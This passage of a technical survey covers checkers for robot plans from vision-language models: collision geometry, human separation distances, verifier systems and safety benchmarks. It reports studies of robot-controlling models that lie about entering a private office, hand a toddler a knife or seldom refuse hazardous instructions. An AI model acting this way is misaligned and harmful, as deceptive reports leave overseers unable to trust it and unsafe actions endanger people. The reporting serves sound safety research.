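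Two spheres touch when the distance between their centres equals the sum of their radii. The checker can therefore enlarge the glass to a radius of 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 and treat the gripper as a single point. The start and end of the path are both √(0.12² + 0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.123 from the centre of the glass. This is more than 0.09, so a checker that tested only the waypoints would accept the path.

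To test the segment, the checker finds the point on it that is closest to the glass. It computes

*s* = (**g** − **a**) · (**b** − **a**) / |**b** − **a**|²

and limits *s* to the range from 0 to 1. The closest point is then **a** + *s*(**b** − **a**). Here *s* = 0.0288 / 0.0576 = 0.5, which gives (0.02, −0.07, 0.70), halfway along the path. That point is only 0.028 from the centre of the glass, so the path fails. The distance is even smaller than the radius of the glass, which means the middle of the gripper would go through it.

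The threshold of 0.09 m rules out contact only if every position is exact. Adding a 3 cm error margin, which suits a careful setup with an exact motion planner, raises the threshold to 0.12 m, and the two endpoints exceed it by about 3 mm. If the rule also requires 10 cm of clearance, the threshold becomes 0.22 m and the endpoints fail too.

The formula works for a straight segment and a sphere. For curved paths or irregular obstacles, a checker can test a series of positions along the path, provided that it doesn't skip over a collision. In *STITCHER* (Levy and Lopez, 2025), a drone planner divides the distance to the nearest obstacle by the drone's maximum speed. The drone can't hit anything in less than the resulting time, so the planner next tests the drone's position at the end of that time. This makes the tests more frequent near obstacles than in open space.

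The same idea works with distances when a path has no timing. At the start of the example path, the gripper has 3.3 cm of clearance, so the checker can move 3.3 cm along the path before testing again. At that point the clearance is about 1 mm, and the gripper makes contact 3.5 cm into the 24 cm path.

All of this assumes that the gripper moves in straight lines between waypoints, which a learned policy may not do.

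### The arm and its load

An object held by a gripper can hit an obstacle even when the gripper clears it. Suppose the gripper's centre passes 12 cm directly above the centre of the glass, which is more than the required 9 cm. The gripper holds a mug, represented by a sphere of radius 4 cm whose centre is 8 cm below the gripper's. The mug's centre then passes 4 cm above the centre of the glass, but the centres of the two spheres must be at least 8 cm apart, so the mug hits the glass. TraceSpatial-Bench tests only the object, so it can miss collisions between the gripper and an obstacle.

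A trace doesn't contain enough information to check the arm's links. Arms with seven joints, such as the Franka, can hold the gripper still while the elbow swings, so one gripper path allows many elbow paths. If a motion planner will carry out the plan, the checker can get the joint angles from the planner. Some VLAs also output joint angles that would work, but these cover only the next action chunk. Without joint angles, a checker has to reserve all the space the elbow might use or leave the elbow unchecked.

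Industrial safety checks cover the whole robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* notes that engineers generally compute a separate safe distance for each pairing of a moving robot part, tool or load with a part of the person's body. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes how to calculate the space that a robot, its tool and anything attached to the tool could sweep through while stopping. That space changes along the path as the arm's position and speed change.

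### Accepting, rejecting or asking again

A rejection is more useful if it includes the reason. For the glass, the checker could report that the segment passes 2.8 cm from its centre, when the minimum is 9 cm. A VLM could respond by adding a waypoint in the middle of the segment, 8 cm higher in the camera's coordinates, at (0.02, −0.15, 0.70). The repaired plan needs the full test again, because the segments can fail even if the new waypoint is far enough away. Here the waypoint is 10.2 cm from the centre of the glass, but the segments on either side of it pass within 8.6 cm, so the path fails. Raising the middle waypoint by 10 cm instead of 8 cm increases the smallest distance to 9.4 cm, and the path passes.

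Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad plan gets through. Suppose a checker misses 5% of dangerous plans and the model proposes only dangerous ones. The chance that at least one passes in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. This assumes that the misses are independent, which is only roughly true. A limit on attempts is still sensible, and a robot that reaches it should stop somewhere safe or ask a person.

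### Distance from people

A fixed clearance such as 10 cm may be enough for a laptop but too small for an approaching person, who may walk half a metre before the robot detects them and stops.

ISO 10218-2 is the international safety standard for industrial robot applications, and ISO (2025) includes a binding annex on separation distance in the current edition. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the annex took over the formulas from an older technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula for the protective separation distance as

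*S*<sub>p</sub> = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

The terms are:

- *S*<sub>h</sub>, the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops
- *S*<sub>r</sub>, the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake
- *S*<sub>s</sub>, the distance the robot covers while braking
- *C*, how far part of a body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it
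- *Z*<sub>d</sub>, the uncertainty in the person's position
- *Z*<sub>r</sub>, the uncertainty in the robot's position

Let *v*<sub>h</sub> be the person's speed, *v*<sub>r</sub> the robot's speed, *T*<sub>r</sub> the reaction time and *T*<sub>s</sub> the stopping time. If both speeds are constant until the robot brakes, and it then brakes evenly, as Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, assume, the first three terms are

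*S*<sub>h</sub> = *v*<sub>h</sub> (*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>),  *S*<sub>r</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub> *T*<sub>r</sub>,  *S*<sub>s</sub> = ½ *v*<sub>r</sub> *T*<sub>s</sub>

Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the usual default when nothing measures their speed. The robot moves at 0.25 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in 0.3 s, and the last three terms of the formula add up to 0.1 m. Then

*S*<sub>p</sub> = 1.6 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.64 + 0.025 + 0.0375 + 0.1 ≈ 0.80 m

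The person's own movement makes up four-fifths of the total. Comparing only the present distance with a 10 cm rule would therefore be badly wrong, since a person 50 cm away would pass the check but could reach the robot before it stops. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that the smallest distance may occur during braking, so a controller has to predict it.

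#### Why an untimed trace is not enough

The formula requires the robot's speed and stopping time, and a trace without timing gives neither. The 24 cm path past the glass would look the same whether the gripper took one second or a quarter of a second. The table shows the difference for a robot that brakes at about 0.83 m/s², as in the example.

| Robot speed | Stopping time | Person's movement | Robot's movement | Allowances | Separation needed |
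|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.40 m | 0.02 m | 0.10 m | 0.52 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.30 s | 0.64 m | 0.06 m | 0.10 m | 0.80 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.20 s | 2.08 m | 0.70 m | 0.10 m | 2.88 m |

A checker can avoid this problem by assuming the highest speed the controller allows. Hartmann and colleagues list 250 mm/s, the speed in the example, as the standard's upper limit for "reduced speed". If the controller enforces that limit and someone has measured the worst stopping time with the heaviest load, 0.80 m is a reasonable distance for any trace.

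Stopping time is harder to determine for a walking humanoid because it depends on how the robot is balancing and where it is in its stride. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the calculation therefore has to use the longest measured time. By contrast, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes a setup that reacts in 4 ms and stops in 100 ms. Although its arm can move at 5 m/s, it needs only 0.236 m of separation before allowances for reach and for the person's position.

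Reaction time has to include every delay from the camera to the brakes. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the delay of a system that detects people with neural networks. The delay was longest when something happened just after the camera had taken an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. Such delays are a serious problem for a VLA that has to detect people itself. MolmoAct2-Think needs about 0.8 s to compute a chunk at its fastest. If that is the reaction time and the robot takes the same 0.3 s to stop, a person could move 1.76 m before it stops. A separate, faster sensor should detect people instead.

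ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover household robots or places open to the public, so it would not apply to the kitchen in the earlier examples, but the arithmetic is the same. A robot that kept 0.80 m away from everyone could hardly work at a counter beside someone, so a household robot would probably need to limit contact force as well. Bricher and Müller's system combines the two approaches by slowing the robot to a speed at which contact shouldn't injure anyone, instead of stopping it.

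### Systems that check waypoints from a model

Three recent systems run a VLM's waypoints through a checker before sending them to the robot. Two control vehicles rather than arms, which makes the geometry easier, but all three show how much can depend on exactly what the checker tests.

#### An underwater vehicle that asks again

In *CORAL*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system for surveying oyster reefs. A VLM, GPT-5.2, receives a map and the camera image and outputs the next waypoint, either as a numbered cluster of oysters or as forward and sideways distances in whole metres.

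A program then rejects waypoints that lie behind the vehicle, lead back past the previous target, or turn too far from the line of clusters ahead. It checks whether a waypoint lies behind the vehicle both when it sends the query and when the answer arrives, because the vehicle keeps moving during the 10 seconds or so that the VLM takes. If a waypoint fails, the program sends the VLM the reason and requests another.

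The researchers compared the full CORAL system with DREAM, an earlier system that queries the VLM about every movement, and with a version of CORAL that kept the verifier but used DREAM's simple controller. The table gives results from ten simulated reefs.

| System | Oyster clusters covered | Collisions | VLM queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 80.0% | 9 | 1,261 |
| CORAL with the simple controller | 91.4% | 24 | 770 |
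| Full CORAL | 94.3% | 0 | 547 |

The version with the simple controller checked every waypoint and still had 24 collisions, because none of the direction tests accounts for obstacles. The full system avoids collisions with a local planner, which simulates 400 possible movements at a time and uses only collision-free ones. The verifier keeps the vehicle on its route. Without it, coverage fell to 67.1% and departures from the route rose from 3 to 30.

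The verifier also misses some routing errors. Where a reef branches, a waypoint can lie ahead of the vehicle and follow the line of clusters but start a route that loops back to an area already surveyed. The verifier still passes each waypoint on that route. A checker for a robot arm could miss similar errors if it tested only the next point and not the path to the end of the task.

The zero collisions come from simulations in which the system received perfect depth maps. The researchers describe a trial in a pool about 3.7 m across, where the vehicle had estimated depth and a sonar for avoiding obstacles. It touched nothing and covered 80–90% of the oyster patches.

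#### A drone with a supervisor and a planner

Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026), in *VLN on the Fly*, ran a small VLM on a drone that flies to objects such as a chair or a bin. The VLM names one of nine regions of the camera image. The software takes the median depth in that region, which is far more reliable than the depth at one pixel, and lifts the centre of the region to a 3D goal. A supervisor releases the goal only if:

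- the goal lies within a box around the take-off point
- the VLM has named the same region three times in a row with enough confidence

A local planner then looks for a collision-free path on an occupancy map built from depth camera data. If it can't find one, the drone doesn't follow a path to that goal.

In a mostly open room, the drone reached its target in 13 of 15 flights. Six more flights had obstacles in the way. Three of these reached the target, and one stopped 21 cm from it, just outside the 20 cm limit for success. In the other two, the supervisor never released a goal, so the drone did not set off. Refusing to move is a good way for a checker to fail, but a third of the obstacle flights is a high rate.

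No flight hit anything, but only four followed a path through the obstacles. A system that crashed on one flight in three would still complete four flights safely about 20% of the time. In those four flights, the drone strayed from its planned path by an average of 17.6 cm. A path that clears an obstacle by 10 cm isn't safe for a vehicle that strays that far, so the safety margin has to include tracking error.

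Requiring three matching answers filters out random errors but not consistent ones. Tayar and colleagues replayed recorded images and asked the VLM for a fire extinguisher that wasn't there. In 66% of the images, it correctly answered that the object was not visible. In the rest it named a region, and 79% of the time that region was the centre, where the bin stood. It therefore made the same mistake in about 27% of all images. Consecutive images look alike, so three matching wrong answers in a row are quite possible, and the drone would then fly safely to the wrong object.

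#### Harvesting arms with no timetable

In *From Vision to Harvest*, Inukollu, Zaman and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to plan fruit picking for machines with several arms. The arms slide along a shared rail and can't pass one another. The VLM receives an orchard image and outputs a list of 3D waypoints for each arm, in picking order but without times.

The researchers check only the order of the arms, because a normal collision check compares the arms' positions at each moment and the plan doesn't include times. If any fruit assigned to one arm lies to the right of a fruit assigned to the next arm on the right, the checker counts the plan as a collision. It doesn't repair the plan or request another.

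Such plans can be feasible, although Inukollu and colleagues describe them as mechanically infeasible. Suppose the left arm has a fruit at 0.6 m along the rail and the right arm has one at 0.5 m. The left arm can pick its fruit while the right arm works at 0.9 m, then move back to 0.2 m so that the right arm can come to 0.5 m. The arms never pass each other, yet the check fails the plan because the times are missing. For the same reason, it can also pass a plan that leads to a crash. If neighbouring arms have fruits 2 cm apart in the correct order and reach for them at the same time, the arms will collide because they are wider than that.

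The share of scenes with a violation varied widely between models. The table compares it with how accurately the models located apples.

| Model | Order violations, apple scenes | Order violations, citrus scenes | Apples with a waypoint within 1 m | Apples with a waypoint within 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 4.3% | 41.9% | 2.1% |
| GLM | 17.9% | 25.0% | 86.9% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.1% | 31.3% | 81.0% | 27.4% |
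| GPT-5.5-Pro | 42.2% | 37.4% | 93.8% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86.4% | 82.8% | 98.2% | 21.8% |

GPT-4o looks the safest of these models on both citrus and apples, but it missed most of the apples, and a plan that visits fewer fruits has fewer chances to break the rule. A violation rate means little without a measure of how much of the task the plan covers. The waypoints are also far too inaccurate for a fine collision check. For more than a third of the apples, even GLM either missed the fruit or placed the waypoint over 25 cm away.

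### False passes

A false pass is a dangerous plan that the checker accepts. Three causes are especially important for robot arms.

**Hidden obstacles.** A plan can pass a collision check and still hit something the camera couldn't see. If the camera is 1 m above a table, a cereal box 30 cm tall and 1 m away hides about 43 cm of the tabletop behind it, enough to conceal a glass or a hand. Treating unseen space as occupied prevents these false passes, but it also forbids reaching behind the box. A second camera on the other side of the table is better where there is room for one. Clear glass can be missing from the obstacle model even when it is in full view.

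A robot's elbow or forearm can hit a person even when the trace takes the gripper around them, and a more accurate trace of the gripper would not prevent this.

**Moving people.** A check made before the movement uses people's positions at that moment, so the path may not stay clear as they move. A household task may take 7.5 seconds, long enough for someone walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 12 m. The robot therefore needs a monitor that runs throughout the movement. Some monitors calculate all the space that the person and the robot could each reach before the robot stops, and intervene only if the two regions overlap. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), this lets a robot keep working with a person about 20 cm away, as long as sensors track the person continuously.

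Lifting errors can also cause false passes, and so can a policy that leaves the path.

### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when the checker rejects a harmless plan, most often because the plan involves intended contact. A robot has to touch a glass to pick it up, so any plan for the grasp ends inside the enlarged obstacle. The same is true of pressing a button, wiping a table or putting a mug in a rack. Without exceptions for intended contact, a checker would reject nearly every useful plan.

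The simplest exception ignores collisions near the target, as ReKep's path solver does within 5 cm. But this also ignores collisions with anything else near the target, including the fingers of someone holding the glass. A narrower exception would allow only the gripper's fingers to touch the glass, and only at low speed on the last segment, while keeping full clearance from every other object. The checker would then have to distinguish points on the glass from points on a hand, which takes more than geometry.

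Large margins cause false alarms too. Under the earlier error budget, a 10 cm rule requires 22 cm, which would block most routes across a crowded counter. Distance rules for people cause similar problems in factories. Bajrami and colleagues found that a large protective zone lets a robot work fast, but people who are only walking past keep stopping it. They recorded where workers actually stood in two factory cells and used the results to propose new zones. The safety distance in one cell shrank from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

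Some alarms occur because the system treats every moving object as a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe robots that slow down or stop for driverless carts as they would for workers. They propose using thermal cameras to tell the two apart, so that robots can keep less distance from carts than from people. Mistaking a worker for a cart would be much worse than stopping unnecessarily, so the shorter distance should apply only when the system is very sure that the object is a cart.

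## What a drawn plan shows a checker and what a written plan shows

A collision check treats a laptop and a cushion both as shapes to avoid. Many household rules depend on what an object is, what it contains or who owns it, and a path records none of that. A written plan often includes this information, but it rarely gives usable distances.

Suppose a robot has to carry a full mug of coffee across a desk. An open laptop stands in the middle, a person's hand rests on a mouse to the right of it, and a pill bottle stands on the coaster where the mug should go. The robot's VLM writes this plan:

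> Move the pill bottle off the coaster. Carry the mug behind the laptop, keep clear of the hand, and put the mug on the coaster.

Positions on the desk are in metres from its front left corner, first to the right and then towards the back. The mug is at (0.10, 0.30), the coaster at (1.10, 0.55) and the hand at (0.95, 0.15). The laptop extends from 0.40 to 0.75 across the desk and from 0.15 to 0.40 towards the back. Both of these paths for the mug fit the written plan:

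- path A: (0.10, 0.30), (0.35, 0.55), (0.80, 0.55), (1.10, 0.55)
- path B: (0.10, 0.30), (0.35, 0.55), (0.80, 0.45), (1.10, 0.55)

### Distance: "stay 30 cm from the hand"

For this rule, the checker needs the hand's position, the path in metres and the size of the gripper and its load. The closest-point calculation in the previous section puts path A within 40 cm of the hand and path B within 33 cm. Adding 5 cm for the gripper and mug and 3 cm for errors raises the minimum to 38 cm, so path A passes and path B fails. These distances ignore height, which is cautious because any difference in height would increase them. If a learned controller carries out the path, the error margin rises to about 12 cm and both paths fail.

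The words "keep clear" fit either path. If the VLM had written "stay 30 cm from the hand", it would only have repeated the rule, and the checker would still have no movement to measure. The path doesn't show where the hand is, so a camera has to locate it.

A checker can also report how comfortably a path passes. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, gives each rule a margin. For this rule, the margin is

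*ρ* = min<sub>t</sub> [ *d*(*t*) − 0.30 ]

where *d*(*t*) is the clearance in metres at time *t*. Without the allowance for errors, *ρ* is +0.05 for path A and about −0.02 for path B. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores recorded robot runs in simulation with STL rules. It counts a run as safe only if the margin for all the applicable rules together is zero or more.

### Meaning: "no liquid above electronics"

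Here the checker needs to know that the mug contains liquid, that the laptop is electronic and that the mug will pass above it. The written plan names both objects, and the drawn path shows whether the mug passes over the laptop. A straight line from the mug to the coaster would cross the back left corner of the laptop. The same line would be harmless if the robot were carrying a stapler.

If the VLM had written only "put the mug on the coaster", the plan would have left out the laptop, because the task doesn't involve it. A written plan can easily omit hazards along the way, but a drawn path shows that the route crosses the laptop whether or not the model detected it.

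A flat path on the camera image can mislead the checker here too. If the camera looks at the desk from an angle, a mug held high in front of the laptop covers the laptop in the image without being above it. To tell the two cases apart, the checker needs positions in metres or a camera directly overhead.

Even a complete record of the movement wouldn't show whether coffee spilled. According to *SafeVLA-Bench*, detecting actual spills, heat damage and closeness to people requires signals beyond those the benchmark uses. A limit on the mug's tilt, such as a ReKep keypoint rule, would make a spill less likely.

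### Permission: "ask before touching medicine"

The checker has to know that the bottle contains medicine, that the robot plans to touch it and that a person has agreed. The written plan includes the step of moving the bottle, and a fuller version could put "ask the user" first. The drawn plan for the move would start at the bottle, but it would look the same for a salt shaker.

Neither a drawn plan nor a written plan contains the user's answer, so a checker should take it from a log of the conversation, even if the model writes that the user agreed. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in control of a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The robot's recorded positions would show where it went, but not whether it had permission.

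*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark Google DeepMind (2026) introduced to test whether a model that directs a VLA enforces safety constraints and asks a person when something is unclear.

### Force: "do not squeeze"

To hold a mug between two fingers, friction has to support its weight. Each finger must press with at least

*F* = *m* *g* / (2*μ*)

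where *m* is the mass, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *μ* is the friction coefficient between finger and mug. A full mug of 0.6 kg with *μ* = 0.5 needs about 5.9 N from each finger. If the mug is wet and *μ* falls to 0.25, it needs 11.8 N. A paper cup might crumple at that force, yet the path would be identical.

A written plan helps a checker a little in setting a force limit. "Gently" has no unit, but "paper cup" would let the checker look up a sensible maximum. The motor controller or a force sensor then has to enforce that limit.

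| Rule | From the written plan | From the path | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 30 cm from the hand | That a hand is present | Distances, once in metres | The hand's position |
| No liquid above electronics | The objects, if the plan includes them | Whether the mug passes over the laptop | Whether the mug is full |
| Ask before touching medicine | The object and the order of the steps | Where contact will happen | The person's answer |
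| Do not squeeze | Perhaps the material | Nothing | The force limit and the measured force |

### The case for geometry

Lee and colleagues let users steer MolmoAct with a drawn line because they saw three weaknesses in steering by language alone. A model needs many varied examples to connect words reliably with movements, words are "inherently ambiguous about magnitudes, scales, and endpoints", and fine-tuned models tend to respond badly to unfamiliar phrasing. The researchers also argue that describing a complex 3D path in words loses much of its spatial and temporal detail.

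Ambiguity in a written plan matters most to a checker. "Near the edge of the desk" could mean 2 cm or 20 cm, and two careful readers might disagree about which is safe. A drawn path has an endpoint, so a program can measure the distance from that endpoint to the edge, get the same answer every time and repeat the test for every new plan.

A 2D trace lacks depth, and even a 3D waypoint can be 10 cm off, so Lee and colleagues exaggerate when they call traces unambiguous.

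### The case for text

People who favour written rules argue that many dangers have little to do with distance. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, the first in a series of physical-safety benchmarks, and tested robot "constitutions", which are rules of safe behaviour written in ordinary language and placed at the start of a model's prompt. Unlike a line on an image, such a rule can refer to an object's purpose, the age of the person receiving it or a condition such as "if the hand moves, wait".

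A robot can bring a knife to a cook or to a toddler along the same slow, collision-free path. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, the model Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A distance rule might have stopped the robot close to the child, but it would have treated a teddy bear the same way. A checker who reads the written plan "bring the knife to the child" can see the problem before the robot moves.

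Text also needs no calibration. If someone bumps the camera, every lifted waypoint shifts, but "behind the laptop" means the same as before.

A model may not refuse a dangerous instruction even when the danger is stated in words. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reported on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three models controlled real two-armed robots and were given instructions for five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that task every time. A separate checker that reads the instruction is therefore worth having even when the robot's own model can read it.

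### How well people read drawn plans

Lee and colleagues tested whether people liked MolmoAct's traces. Ten participants wrote 87 instructions for 30 internet images of tabletops and scenes for mobile robots. MolmoAct, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and HAMSTER's path-drawing model drew traces for them. Participants then compared the traces without knowing which model had drawn them, and cast over 1,000 votes.

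The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. A lead of *D* points means that the higher-rated model should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

MolmoAct had the highest rating, and its 95% confidence interval didn't overlap those of the others, which is good evidence that people found its traces a better match for the instructions. In a similar test on videos of simulated robots, 100 people cast over 1,500 votes, and MolmoAct won 58% of its comparisons with SpatialVLA and 81% of those with OpenVLA.

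Preferring one trace to another doesn't show that a voter can spot a dangerous one. Voters may prefer a trace that crosses the laptop and ends on the coaster to one that avoids the laptop but ends beside the coaster. If both traces are dangerous, the vote still raises one model's rating. Because the images came from the internet, no robot carried out the traces in those scenes, so there were no collisions to compare anyone's judgement with.

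A test of how well people spot dangerous plans would show them a mix of safe and dangerous plans whose outcomes are known from simulation or real runs. It would record how many dangerous plans they miss, how many safe ones they reject and how long they take. The same test could compare a path drawn as a line on a screen with one shown in an augmented-reality headset, where people can see the path's height instead of guessing it.

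A reader's rejections are also less reliable when dangerous plans are rare. Suppose 10 plans in 1,000 are dangerous, and a reader rejects 90% of them but also 5% of the safe ones. The reader rejects 9 dangerous plans and about 50 safe ones, and misses 1 dangerous plan. Only about one rejection in six or seven is correct, and a reader who learns this may stop looking carefully.

Time limits a human checker even more. In MolmoAct's simulated tests, the model draws a new trace after every eight actions. If a robot took 15 actions per second, a person would have about half a second to judge each trace. People can reasonably review the first plan for a task, but a program has to check the updates.

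### How well models read a scene for danger

A VLM could replace the human reader, since it can keep looking at plans without getting bored. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested some of the necessary skills with ASIMOV-2.0. It has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on reports from US emergency departments
- 287 generated videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous
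- 164 generated images with a rule about the robot's limits, such as the heaviest object it can lift

In the written scenarios, the leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) picked the most likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. Judging the effects of a proposed action was harder. The top score was 74% for judging how the action would change the risk and 66% for judging how severe an injury could still be afterward. These two scores are more relevant to plan checking, because a checker has to judge the situation that an action will create.

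The models also did worse at recognising risks in video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The gap was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its estimate of the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury was off by less than 0.75 seconds on average. That is impressive but still a long time for a robot, since a gripper moving at 0.25 m/s travels almost 19 cm in 0.75 seconds.

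Smaller models, which are easier to run on a robot, usually scored lower. GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at recognising the type of injury.

The image test is the closest to a check of a spatial plan. The model receives a rule and a request such as "point to the items that meet your constraints", and answers with image coordinates. An answer breaks the rule if any point falls inside a box that people drew around a forbidden object. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had the most trouble with the type and shape of the gripper, for example when an object would swing out of a simple clamp.

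In one example, the robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the image shows a smoking, glowing rope. In its written reasoning, a model identified the rope as the part to avoid. But it misread the request as asking for the forbidden items, so it answered with a point on the rope, labeled "hot, smoking rope". Someone reading the reasoning might have approved the plan because the hazard was right, but a program that compared the point with the hazard would have caught the mistake.

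Jindal and colleagues reduced such errors by fine-tuning a model on only 200 examples. The model learned to list the objects in the image and mark each as allowed or forbidden before choosing its points. It had the lowest violation rate of the models they tested, and its reasoning became about half as long. A program could also easily compare the list with the final points.

Those results are from September 2025, and newer models do better on related tests. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a robot planning model that delegates movement to a VLA, beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. It is still imprecise at locating events in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds.

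In December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always safe when answering questions about a situation in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. The researchers chose the situations to bring out failures, so the rates don't predict what would happen in an ordinary home. The results suggest, though, that a checker's score on written scenarios is a poor guide to how well it will judge a real scene.

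None of these tests requires a model to judge a path that someone else has drawn. In the desk scene, a VLM would have to notice the line, work out its height and estimate its distance from the hand. Simple arithmetic works far better for that last step, and the VLM is more useful for recognising the hand, the medicine and the coffee.

### Naming the hazard in words and enforcing the distance in metres

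A combined check gives each kind of question to the tool that suits it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a system called SAFE-SMART that translates safety requirements from ordinary language into STL formulas and tests robot trajectories against them. The rule about liquids could become

**G** ¬( liquid(load) ∧ electronic(*o*) ∧ above(load, *o*) )

where **G** means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and *o* is any object on the desk. A VLM can decide whether the load is liquid and which objects are electronic. A program can then test "above" at every position on the path. If the VLM takes the laptop for a tray, the formula gives the wrong answer however precise the path is.

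Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, built a working system along these lines for two robots on a floor. One is a four-legged robot with a camera, and the other is a small car without one. The camera's view serves both robots:

1. A VLM outlines and labels the objects, free floor and goal in the camera image, and gives each item a confidence score.
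2. A program projects the outlines onto the floor to get positions in metres.
3. It enlarges every obstacle by a safety radius.
4. A language model reads the scene description and proposes one of five actions: proceed, avoid and proceed, replan, hold or stop.
5. For each robot, a program calculates every position the robot could reach over a short period, allowing for disturbances.

The system lets a robot move only if all these positions avoid the enlarged obstacles, stay inside the free corridor and don't overlap with the positions the other robot could reach. If only the corridor test fails, the robot has to replan. If either of the other tests fails, it stops. The language model can't override the result, and an approved command expires after a set time.

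The safety radius is

*r*<sub>safe</sub> = *r*<sub>robot</sub> + *r*<sub>loc</sub> + *r*<sub>perc</sub> + *r*<sub>delay</sub> + *r*<sub>margin</sub>

The terms cover the robot's size, errors in its estimated position, errors in perception, the robot's movement during processing and a reserve for everything else. The perception term grows when the VLM is less confident or when the projection onto the floor is less accurate. Dwedar and colleagues use both confidence and projection accuracy because a confident detection can still be projected to the wrong place.

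This is a sound way to turn uncertainty into distance, but the formula doesn't depend on what the object is. A hand and a cardboard box get the same radius if the VLM's confidence is the same for both. To enforce the rules on the desk, a checker would add a term that depends on the label, such as 30 cm for a hand and 0 cm for a book.

The delay term can easily become the largest. At 0.25 m/s, a one-second cycle adds 25 cm. Added to 30 cm for the rule and 5 cm for the gripper, this would forbid everything within 60 cm of the hand, including the coaster, which is 43 cm away. The term also leaves out the hand's own movement, so a faster sensor should track positions while the VLM labels objects occasionally.

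Projection onto a flat surface misplaces objects raised above it. If the camera is 1 m above the desk and a hand hovers 10 cm above it, 0.80 m away horizontally, the line of sight through the hand meets the desk at 0.80 / (1 − 0.10) = 0.89 m. The checker would place the hand 9 cm too far from the camera, an error that measured depth avoids.

The most serious weakness is that an object the VLM misses gets no radius. The corridor test may help if the VLM did not mark the space around the object as free, but both answers come from the same model. A safer design would take every obstacle from a depth sensor, give each a default clearance and use labels only to increase it. An unrecognised hand would then still get 10 cm, though it should have 30 cm.

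Software that recognises people shouldn't be the only thing protecting them. Hansen and Xu found that Gemini Robotics ER 2 could stop a humanoid when a person came near and restart it once the area was clear, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the company's stop-for-people feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Marking a keep-out area by hand

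A person can also mark the hazard by drawing around it. *AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lets people instruct household robots by sketching on a photograph of the room. A stroke can mark a route, an area to clean or an area to avoid, and a short phrase can add a condition, such as wiping the counter but avoiding the plant. The researchers find language too ambiguous for complex spatial requests and freehand sketches too imprecise to interpret alone, so their network combines both with the photograph.

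Their user studies involved 32 people, including older adults. Among participants aged 65 or over, 92% specified a cleaning task within three attempts, compared with 48% using a tablet interface with ordinary controls. These results are about giving instructions, but they suggest that people with no training in robotics can draw an area to avoid.

AnyUser feeds the sketch into a learned network, which chooses among seven basic commands, such as moving forward, turning or covering an area. The marked area influences that choice but is not a strict limit. For a safety check, a program should keep the outline and test the path against it directly.

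An outline on a photograph is flat, so the program has to turn it into a volume. For the laptop, it could use measured depth to convert the pixels that lie on the laptop into 3D points, ignore their heights to get a footprint on the desk, and extend that footprint upward as far as the arm can reach. The volume has to be that tall because coffee spilled from any height above the laptop could land on it. With 8 cm added on every side for the mug and for errors, the footprint runs from 0.32 to 0.83 m across the desk and from 0.07 to 0.48 m towards the back. Path A stays outside the volume, but Path B has a waypoint inside it, at (0.80, 0.45), so Path B fails this rule as well as the distance rule.

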